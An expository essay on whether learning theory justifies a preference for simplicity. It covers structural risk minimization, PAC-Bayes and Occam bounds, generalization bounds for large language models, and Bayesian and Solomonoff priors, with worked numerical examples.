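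The shopper can't work this out from the theory, because it depends on what overripe mangoes taste like. In Sterkenburg's view, this kind of prior knowledge limits how far anyone should follow the advice. People have to express their prior beliefs about a problem as a hypothesis class, usually with some leeway, and the argument recommends the simplest class compatible with those beliefs. It therefore favours simple assumptions, which is different from favouring simple conclusions.

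The computer scientist Pedro Domingos complained in 1999 that theorems like these don't show how to select a small class that contains a good hypothesis. Sterkenburg agrees, and this gap limits the usefulness of the core argument. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues could still design a network for reading handwritten digits by cutting its free parameters as far as they thought safe, with the VC dimension in mind. But people often know too little about a problem to commit to a small class, and modern deep learning mostly uses very rich classes that fit almost anything. For these rich classes, the core argument shows little more than that they lack a guarantee.

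### Structural risk minimization

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimization for people who can't choose one small class in advance. The method starts with a sequence of classes and uses the data to help select one.

In the mango example, let $H_n$ contain all rules that label as good at most $n$ separate stretches of the softness scale. The band rule belongs to $H_1$, and the list rule, whose three stretches are single points, belongs to $H_3$. The classes are nested, since each contains all the earlier ones, and $H_n$ has VC dimension $2n$. Their union has infinite VC dimension. A learner that minimizes only the empirical error over this union can give every good mango in the sample its own tiny stretch, and overfit as badly as the list rule.

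The shopper also gives each class a weight $w(n)$, such as one half for $H_1$, one quarter for $H_2$ and so on, with a total of at most 1. The weights divide up the permitted probability of failure. The uniform convergence bound for $H_n$ may fail with probability $w(n)\,\delta$, so the probability that any of the bounds fails is at most $\delta$. Every hypothesis in every class is then subject to a valid bound at the same time, but the margin differs from class to class:

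$$\varepsilon_n = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(H_n) + \ln(1/w(n)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Structural risk minimization picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of empirical error and $\varepsilon_n$, the smallest margin among the classes $H_n$ that contain it. The added term penalizes capacity, and engineers call it a regularization term. With 1,000 mangoes and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is about 0.075 for rules with one stretch and 0.173 for rules with ten. The learner therefore chooses a rule with ten stretches only if it beats the best rule with one stretch by almost ten percentage points on the sample. With 100,000 mangoes, a lead of one percentage point is enough.

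A low weight also raises the penalty, whatever the capacity of the class. With infinitely many classes, the weights must shrink towards zero, so sufficiently late classes always receive a heavy penalty. The shopper can even put a weight on each hypothesis, and then capacity plays no role, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds.

The method has the same two guarantees as before, in altered form. If it picks $\hat h$ from the class $H_{\hat n}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

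$$L_D(\hat h) \le L_S(\hat h) + \varepsilon_{\hat n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_D(\hat h) \le \min_{n}\,\min_{h \in H_n}\big[L_D(h) + 2\varepsilon_n\big].$$

The left-hand inequality is the "what you see is what you get" guarantee, with a margin that depends on the class chosen. The right-hand inequality is the reliability guarantee, which statisticians call an oracle bound because only an oracle would know which class achieves the minimum, and so how large the margin is.

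Still, the reliability guarantee is much stronger than universal consistency, because the necessary sample size depends only on which hypothesis the shopper wants to match, and not on the unknown distribution as it does under universal consistency. About 9,100 mangoes are enough to come within five percentage points of the best rule with one stretch, and about 47,900 for the best rule with ten. The shopper can calculate both numbers before buying any fruit, but can't know which is needed.

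### Does the ordering have to match the world?

The penalty depends on the choice of hypothesis classes and their order. If that order helps only when good hypotheses come early, the argument still seems to assume that the world is simple, in whatever sense the order defines.

Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that every successful appeal to simplicity stands in for facts about the subject. When nineteenth-century astronomers discovered a comet, they first fitted a parabola to its positions, then an ellipse if that failed, then a hyperbola. They never began with a straight line, which most people would consider simpler than all three. The order came from gravitational theory and from what they knew about comets. Gravity makes comets follow one of these curves, and comets typically have such elongated orbits that near the sun, where we see them, the path is hard to tell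 from a parabola. Similarly, the people who compute tide tables fit a sum of waves to past water levels, but they use waves whose periods come from the motions of the moon and the sun rather than the standard mathematical series.

Norton also shows how an ordering can mislead. He generates points from the line $y = x$ with very little noise, then replaces $x$ by its arcsine $z$, so the true curve becomes $y = \sin z$. Polynomials in $z$ of degree one to four all fit the data well within the observed range but go wrong as soon as we extrapolate. No polynomial in $z$ is the true curve. Ordering polynomials by degree works with $x$ but fails with $z$, although the VC dimensions are the same for both.

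Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, put the objection into numbers. They consider a simple family of models and a complex one, neither of which contains the other, and two possible worlds. In the simple world the data come from a model in the simple family, plus some noise, and in the complex world they come from a model in the complex family. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_C$ be the margins for the two families, and $\Delta$ the difference between the lowest true risks that they can achieve. A learner picks a model from the right family with probability at least $1-\delta$ under these conditions:

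| Method | Simple world | Complex world |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimization | $\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_C < \lvert\Delta\rvert$ | $\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_C < \lvert\Delta\rvert$ |
| Structural risk minimization | $2\varepsilon_S < \lvert\Delta\rvert$ | $2\varepsilon_C < \lvert\Delta\rvert$ |

The margins shrink as the sample grows, and $\varepsilon_S$ is always the smaller, so the penalty helps in the simple world and hurts in the complex one. For example, suppose the families have equal weights and VC dimensions of 2 and 20, and $\Delta$ is ten percentage points. By the simplified formula above, empirical risk minimization needs about 5,300 cases in either world. Structural risk minimization needs about 2,300 in the simple world and 9,500 in the complex one.

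Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple models sometimes "provably slows down" learning, which is more than their theorems show. The theorems give sample sizes that are sufficient but may not be necessary, and as Sterkenburg notes, comparing such upper limits doesn't settle which method is faster. The conclusion also depends on the goal, since under the theorems picking the wrong family is a failure even when that family predicts better from few data. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues are still right that the strength of the guarantee depends on how well the ordering suits the world.

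### The luckiness argument

Norton concedes that investigating the simplest hypothesis first is good advice even in a world with no bias toward simplicity, because that hypothesis is the easiest to handle and usually the quickest to refute. But he considers this a merely practical benefit. Sterkenburg thinks a penalty on capacity is more than convenient, because it also serves the goal of making few mistakes on new cases. He relies on an idea that the statistician Peter Grünwald calls luckiness, which is that a learner using the penalty gains a lot if the ordering happens to suit the world and loses little if it doesn't.

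Take 100 nested classes, where the $n$-th has VC dimension $n$, and give each a weight of 1/100. Let the permitted probability of failure be 0.05. Without a penalty, a learner that minimizes the empirical error over the largest class has a margin proportional to

$$\sqrt{100 + \ln 20} \approx \sqrt{103.0}.$$

With the penalty, if the best hypothesis first appears in class $n$, the margin is proportional to

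$$\sqrt{n + \ln 100 + \ln 20} \approx \sqrt{n + 7.6}.$$

The sample size and the constant cancel out when we compare the two:

| First class that contains the best hypothesis | Margin with the penalty, as a share of the margin without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 25 | 56% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 75 | 90% |
| 100 | 102% |

The penalty improves the guarantee if the best hypothesis is in any of the first 95 classes. In the worst case, it makes the margin about 2% larger. This increase is small because it comes only from the weights. Dividing the probability of failure among 100 classes adds just $\ln 100$, or 4.6, under the square root, while finding a good hypothesis in class 25 removes 75.

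The argument is much weaker when there are few classes. Sterkenburg also compares straight lines with quadratic curves on a chart with two features. For lines and polynomial curves like these, the VC dimension equals the number of coefficients, which is three for a line and six for a general quadratic, not 4 and 5 as Sterkenburg states. With the correct dimensions, the penalty reduces the margin by 14% in the lucky case and increases it by 4% in the unlucky one, a reasonable but hardly compelling trade-off. With Sterkenburg's dimensions, the trade-off would be poor, since the margin would fall by only 2% in the lucky case and still rise by 4% in the unlucky one.

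The percentages compare guarantees, so they don't show that the penalty never worsens results by more than 2% in practice. In an unlucky case, a learner with the penalty might do considerably worse than one without it while both stay within their bounds. The luckiness argument applies to people who choose methods by their guarantees because they don't know the distribution.

### Recognizing an unlucky choice

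Sterkenburg points out another weakness in the argument. People turn to structural risk minimization because their class is too rich for the ordinary guarantee to be useful. If they are unlucky, the new guarantee is only 2% worse than the ordinary one, but that still leaves them without a useful guarantee.

This is where the "what you see is what you get" guarantee comes in, because it can show the shopper whether the ordering was a lucky choice. Take the same 100 classes and a sample of 1,000 mangoes. The margin is about 11 percentage points for class 5 and 31 for class 90. There are three kinds of result:

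- The learner picks a hypothesis from class 5 that is wrong about 3% of the sample. Its true risk is then at most about 14%, and the shopper can use it.
- The learner picks a hypothesis from class 5 that is wrong about 40% of the sample. Its true risk is then at least about 29%. The ordering has failed, and the shopper knows it.
- The learner picks a hypothesis from class 90 that is wrong about 3% of the sample. The true risk could be anything up to 34%. But the penalty for class 90 is so much larger that the learner would have preferred any hypothesis from class 5 with a training error below 23%. Evidently there was none, which suggests that the good hypotheses don't come early in this ordering.

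In the last two cases Sterkenburg advises going back to the drawing board, but the guarantees cover only orderings that someone chose before seeing the data. A shopper who has seen the sample could write down a very complicated rule that fits it perfectly and put that rule in a class of its own at the head of a new sequence. The learner would then return the rule with hardly any penalty. Philosophers have discussed this trick as the "subfamily problem". Sterkenburg answers that the bounds don't apply to it, since nothing guaranteed in advance that this particular rule would fit. The same answer applies to an honest shopper who designs a better ordering after the first one has failed, so she needs a new sample of mangoes to use with it.

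### Is a penalty the only way?

The full argument for structural risk minimization has the same form as the core argument. To have the two guarantees for a complex class, one must trade fit for simplicity. One should aim to have both guarantees, so one should make that trade.

Sterkenburg admits a gap in the first premise. The fundamental theorem proved the corresponding premise in the core argument, but no known theorem shows that every method with the new guarantees has to make this trade-off. Sterkenburg does prove that if the class has infinite VC dimension, empirical risk minimization can't match a given hypothesis at a sample size that works for every distribution.

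For any large sample size $m$, the proof uses $2m$ cases that the class shatters, and each label is noisy, agreeing with the given hypothesis with probability 2/3. Many of the cases in the sample will occur just once, and some of those will have the wrong label. Because the class can fit any labeling of the cases, a learner that minimizes the empirical error copies these wrong labels. With probability more than 1/45, its true risk is then at least 1/48 higher than that of the given hypothesis, and neither number shrinks as the sample grows.

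This rules out one rival, and Sterkenburg finds it hard to imagine another that has similar guarantees without trading fit for simplicity. In a footnote, he mentions a possible exception, cross-validation, whose theory is still poorly understood.

A more basic method, which uses separate data for the final choice, seems to be a clearer exception. The shopper sets aside 10,000 mangoes, uses the rest to find the best-fitting hypothesis in each of the 100 classes, and keeps whichever of the 100 makes the fewest mistakes on the mangoes set aside. By the usual bound for a finite number of hypotheses, with 95% probability all 100 have error rates on those mangoes within about two percentage points of their true risks. The true risk of the final choice is therefore at most about four points higher than that of the best of the 100, each of which is close to the best in its own class. The shopper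 gets a reliability guarantee much like the oracle bound, and a good estimate of the true risk, without using a penalty.

This method still divides the hypotheses into classes of limited capacity. When data are scarce, it also tends to choose from the small classes, because the best-fitting hypotheses in the large ones overfit and do badly on the mangoes set aside. So a weaker premise still seems to hold, that a learner with a rich class has to control capacity somehow and that a penalty is one way to do it. Sterkenburg similarly suggests retreating to a norm of proceeding "as if" one were trading fit for simplicity. But even the weaker premise is hard to reconcile with large neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, with no explicit penalty, and still predict well.

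### Some ordering, but no particular one

Sterkenburg has a good answer to the charge of circularity. Someone can use a penalty without believing that good hypotheses come early, just as someone can buy insurance without believing that their house will burn down. The guarantees hold in every world that satisfies the i.i.d. assumption, and the possible loss is small. This gives a non-circular reason to choose an ordering in advance and penalize the classes with higher capacity.

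But the same reasoning supports every ordering equally. In the earlier example with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, one learner could put the straight lines in a small early class and all polynomials of degree three or less in a late one. Another could keep the same late class but fill the early one with the special cubics, which are as numerous as the lines. The penalties and the possible gains and losses are the same for both, but the first learner predicts that 0 goes to 0 and the second that it goes to 9. Anyone who trusts the first prediction more needs a reason to put the lines first, like the reason astronomers had for starting with a parabola.

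## PAC-Bayes bounds and the choice of prior

In structural risk minimization, the penalty on a hypothesis depends on the capacity and the weight of its class. If every hypothesis has its own class, each class has a VC dimension of 0, so the penalty depends only on the weight. If we then give larger weights to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, the resulting theorem applies to single hypotheses and gives the shorter ones better guarantees. This seems to provide the justification for Occam's razor that capacity couldn't.

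### The Occam bound

People often call this theorem the Occam bound, and the proof is short. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the same steps for language models. Take a hypothesis $h$ that someone wrote down before seeing the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the probability that $h$ looks much better on the sample than it really is:

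$$P\,[L_D(h) \ge L_S(h) + t] \;\le\; e^{-2mt^2}.$$

With 10,000 cases, for example, the probability that the sample flatters $h$ by two percentage points or more is at most 0.0003.

A learner chooses among many hypotheses, so we give each one a weight $w(h)$ in advance, with a total of at most 1, and allow its guarantee to fail with probability $w(h)\,\delta$. Setting $e^{-2mt^2}$ equal to $w(h)\,\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the margin for $h$. The separate failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ (this step is called a union bound). So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

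$$L_D(h) \;\le\; L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/w(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Description lengths can supply the weights. If no hypothesis's code is the beginning of another's, then the weights $2^{-\text{length}}$ add up to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. With $m = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margins are:

| Description length | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.06 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 |
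| 100,000 bits | 1.86 |

The last margin is useless because no risk exceeds 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. The margin is roughly 0.59 times the square root of the number of bits per training case, so a 100,000-bit hypothesis would have a margin of 0.06 with ten million cases.

The proof needs the i.i.d. assumption, but it doesn't assume that the truth has a short description.

### Giving the short code to a complicated rule

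The proof requires only that the weights add up to at most 1 and that someone fixed them before seeing the sample, so it doesn't depend on simplicity either. Suppose the threshold rule for mangoes has a 100-bit code, and a complicated rule with hundreds of separate intervals of softness has a 10,000-bit code. Before buying any fruit, the shopper swaps these two codes and leaves all the others alone. The weights have the same total, so the bound still holds. But now the complicated rule has the margin of 0.06 and the threshold rule has 0.59.

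Suppose both rules then fit all 10,000 mangoes. A shopper who follows the bound prefers the threshold rule under the old code and the monstrous rule under the new one. The two guarantees are compatible because they are only upper limits on error. Each holds with 95% probability, so both hold with at least 90% probability. When both hold, each rule is wrong about at most 6% of new mangoes, so the two rules disagree about at most 12%.

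Long codes get large margins because there are many of them, which makes a lucky fit more likely, not because the rules they describe are complicated. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Shalizi numbers all programs and lets the learner use only those whose numbers are prime and no larger than the sample size. As the sample grows, most of the permitted programs have enormous numbers and so must be very long, but the guarantee still holds because there are few of them. An equally sparse random set of programs would work as well.

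Sterkenburg and colleagues write that they know of no theorem that robustly connects the simplicity of a single hypothesis to good generalization. The swap shows that the Occam bound is not a counterexample. The bound connects generalization to weights fixed in advance, and those weights correspond to simplicity only if the code was chosen to make them do so.

### Herrmann's anti-Occam theorem

Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) makes a similar criticism of the theorem that Blumer and colleagues published in 1987. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes a learner that very probably finds a hypothesis with low true risk. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant developed the framework in 1984. The theorem covers learners that fit the sample perfectly with a description whose length grows more slowly than the sample. In one version, if the true rule takes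 100 bits, the learner may use up to $100\sqrt{m}$ bits for $m$ cases, which is one bit per case for 10,000 cases and a tenth of a bit for a million. With enough cases, there are far fewer candidate hypotheses than possible labelings, so a perfect fit is good evidence that the hypothesis has low true risk.

Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" learner chooses from an equally small set of the most complex hypotheses and needs no more data than the learner that chooses from the simplest. The first theorem therefore gives no more reason to prefer simple hypotheses than the second gives to prefer complex ones. The two theorems are compatible because both learners also need their small set to contain a hypothesis that fits the data. Herrmann argues that this requires the available hypotheses to be sufficiently similar to the truth, and that the learners' success depends mostly on this unstated assumption.

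Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, find two faults in this argument. First, a hypothesis can have infinitely many descriptions, so there may be no most complex hypotheses. Second, the Occam learner needs no similarity assumption, because its length limit is never below the length of the true rule, which is therefore always among the candidates. A learner that doesn't know this length can start with the shortest descriptions and raise the limit step by step, but an anti-Occam learner has no corresponding starting point because there is no longest description.

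This difference between short and long descriptions is real, but it does little to justify preferring simplicity, because any numbered list of hypotheses has a beginning, even one that starts with very complicated rules. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that any other discrete quantity with a minimum would work in place of length, and they agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They defend Occam learners as a practical choice for people who know little about a problem. In 1990 Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved that, for many kinds of rules, an Occam learner exists whenever any efficient learner does. It therefore makes sense to try one, though it isn't guaranteed to do better than the alternatives.

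### A prior that may be wrong

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the Occam bound to mixtures of hypotheses. The weights chosen in advance are the prior $P$. After seeing the data, the learner chooses new weights $Q$, known as the posterior, and classifies each new case with a hypothesis drawn at random according to $Q$. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a tight version of the theorem. A slightly looser version is easier to read. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$,

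$$E_{h \sim Q}[L_D(h)] \;\le\; E_{h \sim Q}[L_S(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2m}}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_h Q(h) \ln \frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$ measures how far the learner has moved from the prior. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, which gives the Occam bound again with a small extra term. Spreading the weight can make the divergence smaller. Suppose a thousand hypotheses fit equally well, and each has a prior weight of one millionth. The divergence is 13.8 if the learner chooses one of them and 6.9 if it mixes all thousand evenly. A learner therefore gets a better guarantee if it leaves open details that don't affect its accuracy.

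Despite the Bayesian names, the learner may find $Q$ by any method. In Bayesian statistics, the prior is a claim about which hypotheses are probable, and if that claim is wrong, the posterior can assign very high probability to a false hypothesis. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior only divides up $\delta$, the permitted probability of drawing a misleading sample. The guarantee therefore holds for every distribution $D$ and every prior chosen without looking at the sample, even one that gives the best hypotheses almost no weight.

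A bad prior makes the bound loose but not false. *Information on trajectories* (2026) gives an extreme example, a deep network's classifier with a risk of 0.078 on held-out data. With a bell-shaped prior over the last layer's weights, centred on zero, the bound is 41.7. With the same data and method of proof, but with the prior centred on already trained weights, the bound is 0.153.

These bounds are still subject to the no-free-lunch theorems. If the labels are coin flips, almost certainly no hypothesis with a short code fits a large sample well, so the bound will be visibly poor. A good bound on real data therefore shows that the prior favoured something that works, without anyone having to assume so beforehand.

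### Bounds for neural networks

For a long time no such discovery seemed possible for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit parameters, trained on 50,000 images, takes 640 bits per image to write down, so the Occam bound has a margin of about 15. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training cases. They let $Q$ be a distribution over random disturbances of the trained weights. If small disturbances hardly affect accuracy, the distribution can be wide, which reduces its divergence from the prior. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tighter bounds by compressing trained networks into short codes. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) places most later bounds in one of these two traditions.

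Lotfi and colleagues then turned to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Their *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) covers models with over 800 million parameters. It restricts training so that the difference between the random starting weights and the final ones can be described in few bits. The restriction lowered the quality of the models' output, and those with non-vacuous bounds wrote ungrammatical text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). That later paper treats each token, rather than each document, as a data point, which makes the sample far larger, and obtains bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

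Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, found that the bounds improve as models grow, if the training data grow in proportion. They encoded the models by rounding each parameter to about four bits. But a code of this kind gets longer as the number of parameters increases, however little the model has learned.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gets the best bounds for this kind of training by encoding the training process instead of the parameters. A teacher model trains on real text. A student model with the same starting weights generates numbered batches of text from a fixed random seed. At each step, the teacher picks a batch so that the chosen text resembles its own output, and the student trains on that batch. The seed and the list of chosen numbers are enough to rebuild the student exactly. The list is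 short because choosing a batch takes many bits only when the teacher's and student's predictions differ.

For models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes roughly one bit per parameter, or a twentieth of a bit per token. In one experiment, models trained on two billion characters of English text predicted the next character from 96 possibilities. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next character, so uniform guessing would score 4.56. As the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, the bound on the average loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38. When the data also grew with the model, the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss fell to 0.26 for the largest model.

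These guarantees apply only to the student, which approximates the teacher. Because the tokens of a text aren't independent, the theorem bounds the expected loss on the next token given the text preceding it in the training data. Strictly speaking, this covers other possible continuations of the training text, not new documents.

Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones at the same loss, so a model with more parameters can be simpler on this measure. But the measure takes the network's design, starting weights and training method as given. A hypothesis is simple in this sense if such a network can learn it easily, even if the hypothesis has many parameters or is too long to write on a card.

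### Short relative to what?

Fine-tuning an existing model shows even more clearly how the bound depends on what is taken as given. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model of four billion parameters on problems whose answers a program can check. They then trained a student model to imitate the result by adjusting 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The student for mathematics takes 7,726 bits to describe, so with 456,285 training problems the Occam bound gives a margin of about 0.08. In four fields, including programming and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy.

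The 7,726 bits describe only the changes to the original model. Writing out the student from scratch would take billions of bits. The theorem allows this because the language used to describe the student, which was fixed beforehand, includes the original model. The theorem also places no condition on the search, so the first stage of training could adjust far more numbers than the student has, as long as the final hypothesis has a short code. Training the compact model directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, gave a guaranteed accuracy that was 15% lower on average.

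Lamb and colleagues compress the changes even further. They certify judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's replies are safe. For one judge with eight billion parameters, the adjustment is one two-bit number for each of 32 layers, or 64 bits. An earlier scheme also stored a 16-bit scale factor for every layer, for a total of 576 bits. Sharing one scale factor across all layers cuts the total to 80 bits, which would reduce the margin in the Occam bound from 0.14 to 0.05 with 10,000 labelled examples. Across five judges and four benchmarks, the complexity of the adjustment affected the bounds more than the size of the model did.

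Such results depend on the structure of real data, even though the theorems don't. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that the data in many practical problems are highly structured and therefore compressible. Qiu and colleagues measured this structure by training the same kind of model on different data. The model's code stayed short for random strings, which contain nothing to learn, and for repeating strings. It was much longer for images and longest for text. They conclude that text has the most structure a model can learn. This is evidence that networks suit text and images, but experience with such data is what led people to these networks. It doesn't show that the same prior will suit a new kind of problem.

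### Priors fitted to part of the data

The prior must not depend on the sample used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other data. A learner can therefore split its sample, using one part to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound. Suppose the best hypothesis takes 10,000 bits to describe from scratch. With 10,000 cases, its margin is 0.59. Suppose the learner instead uses 5,000 cases to find a first hypothesis, then describes the final one by how it differs from the first. If the difference takes 100 bits, the margin on the other 5,000 cases is 0.085. The margin is smaller because the description is a hundredth as long, while the sample used for the bound is only halved.

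An informative prior helps most when data are scarce. If all 50-token instructions for a language model get equal weight, and each token is one of 50,000 possibilities, the margin on 100 examples is 1.65. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors, and notes that they can tighten the bounds if they capture the structure of the particular data.

Bounds for fine-tuned models work in much the same way, with the original model's training data as the first part of the sample. Lamb and colleagues state explicitly that the original model must be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. This is hard to check when developers don't publish their training data. If the original model was trained on those examples, the certificate is no longer valid, because the model may have memorized them and need only a small change to fit them.

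When the prior comes from data, a "short" description means one for a hypothesis close to the one learned from the first part of the data. In the extreme case, the learner keeps that first hypothesis unchanged, so the difference takes no bits to describe and the margin on the other 5,000 cases is 0.017. This is an ordinary test on held-out data, and it works equally well for simple and complicated rules. Lamb and colleagues prefer bounds that need no held-out data because labelled safety examples are scarce and because a test doesn't show which features of a model are associated with good generalization. But someone who has plenty of labelled cases and only wants to know a hypothesis's true risk can get a better answer from the test, without any preference for simplicity. The test still doesn't explain how to find a hypothesis worth testing. The learner needed an inductive bias to choose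 one from the first 5,000 cases, and the theorem places no condition on that bias.

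## Bayesian accounts and universal priors

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior, but Bayesians also require the prior's weights to represent degrees of belief, which they update by Bayes' theorem once the data are in. A preference for simple hypotheses often seems to emerge from this calculation without having been built in.

### A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin gives a particular sequence of ten tosses with six heads. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. A more flexible one is that it lands heads with some unknown probability $p$, where all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. A fair coin produces any given sequence of ten tosses with probability 1/1024. For the coin of unknown bias, we have to average over all values of $p$:

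$$\int_0^1 p^6(1-p)^4\,dp = \frac{6!\,4!}{11!} = \frac{1}{2310}.$$

Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood of the hypothesis. The sequence is about 2.3 times as probable if the coin is fair, so someone who considered the two hypotheses equally likely at the start should now be 69% confident that the coin is fair.

Some biased coins fit the six heads better than a fair coin does. At $p = 0.6$ the sequence is 1.2 times as probable as with a fair coin. But at $p = 0.9$ it is about a twentieth as probable, and the flexible hypothesis's marginal likelihood is an average over all values of $p$, including those that fit badly. With nine heads instead of six, that marginal likelihood is 1/110, about 9 times the fair coin's.

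The flexible hypothesis does worse on balanced sequences because the probabilities of all 1,024 sequences must add up to 1. Lopsided sequences are more probable under it than under the fair coin, so balanced ones must be less probable. The effect grows with the number of tosses, and exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses favour the fair coin by 25 to 1. People often call the marginal likelihood an automatic Occam's razor because this disadvantage arises without an explicit penalty for the extra parameter.

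### Kelly's charge against the automatic razor

In the 2007 paper, Kelly objects that a bias towards simple possibilities was there from the start and is "merely passed through Bayes' theorem". The coin example resembles Kelly's earlier one of a complex theory that can be true in ten ways. If each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, the fair coin has a probability of 0.5, while the values of $p$ between 0.595 and 0.605 share a probability of 0.005. After six heads in ten tosses, this range has gained on the fair coin by a factor of 1.2, but it started out a hundred times less probable.

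The strength of the effect depends on how thinly we spread the prior, even when the data and the number of parameters stay the same. If we know that the unknown $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and spread the same half of the prior evenly over that range only, the six heads favour the fair coin by just 1.06 to 1.

A uniform prior over $p$ isn't neutral either. It assigns probability zero to the exact value 0.5, and no number of tosses can raise that probability. Anyone who wants to conclude that a coin is fair has to give that value a positive probability beforehand. Kelly infers that Bayesians can't avoid a bias and can only choose which one to adopt.

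Some philosophers have tried to justify the bias toward simplicity itself. Leibniz appealed to the Creator's taste for elegance, and more recent writers appeal to evolution, which might have given us a sense of simplicity that tracks the truth. Kelly finds these premises far more dubious than the theories people use Ockham's razor to defend. The appeal to evolution is also circular in the same way as any appeal to past success.

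### What Bayesians can answer

One Bayesian reply is that a coherent prior needs no further support. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls this the "establishment view", which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rational people hold degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and update them by Bayes' theorem, but they may start with any coherent prior.

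Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, mentions two arguments for coherence. The first is that incoherent beliefs can lead someone to accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. Suppose someone is 60% confident that a coin is fair and 60% confident that it isn't. They should be willing to pay 60 pence for a bet that returns £1 if the coin is fair, and the same for a bet that returns £1 if it isn't. Together the bets cost £1.20 and return £1 whatever happens. The second argument is that for any incoherent set of beliefs there is a coherent set guaranteed to be more accurate. Both arguments seem good, but a confident believer in grue can be coherent as easily as anyone else.

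Another reply is that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree on which events have probability zero, each is certain that their predictions will converge as they see more of the same data. Kelly's objection to convergence arguments applies here too, since the influence of nearly any bias fades this way. Convergence may also take very long. Someone who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the coin being fair needs about 1.6 million tosses, exactly half heads, to reach even odds.

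Savage did not try to remove the subjective element. He accepted that honest people who talk freely and reason correctly may still disagree, and wrote that this "does not distress me". This is probably the soundest of the replies, but it concedes Kelly's main point. Bayes' theorem shows what follows from a preference for the fair coin but does not justify that preference, which remains subjective. This hardly matters with real coins, because people know how mints make them. For cases where the lack of such background knowledge makes it a problem, some computer scientists have proposed a prior that everyone could use.

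### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff published the proposal in 1964. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter defend it as a gold standard for prediction and argue that it does justice to both Occam and Epicurus. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence. Solomonoff's prior keeps them all but gives more weight to those with short programs.

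Let the data be a string of bits, such as 0 for each green emerald and 1 for each blue one. Take a universal machine $U$, which is a computer that can run any program, and choose its input by tossing a fair coin for every bit. A particular program of $\ell$ bits then turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior for a string $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$M_U(x) = \sum_{\rho} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}.$$

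The sum runs over all inputs $\rho$ that make the output begin with $x$, except those that extend a shorter such input. A string therefore has a higher prior if it has shorter programs or more of them. To predict the bit after $x$, we compare $M_U(x0)$ with $M_U(x1)$.

In the emerald example, the program for "all grue" is about ten bits longer than the one for "all green", so its prior weight is about a thousandth as large.

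The same prior can also be written as a weighted average of predictors. Let $\nu_i(x)$ be the probability that predictor $i$ assigns to $x$, and let the weights $w_i$ add up to at most 1. Then

$$M_U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x),$$

where predictors with shorter codes have larger weights. The average covers every predictor that a computer can run, and some more besides.

The main guarantee concerns log loss, the same logarithmic measure that researchers use to score language models. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so the total loss of predictor $i$ on $x$ is $L(\nu_i,x) = -\ln \nu_i(x)$. Since all terms of the average are positive or zero, $M_U(x)$ is at least $w_i\,\nu_i(x)$. The regret relative to predictor $i$ is therefore

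$$L(M_U,x) - L(\nu_i,x) = \ln\frac{\nu_i(x)}{M_U(x)} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

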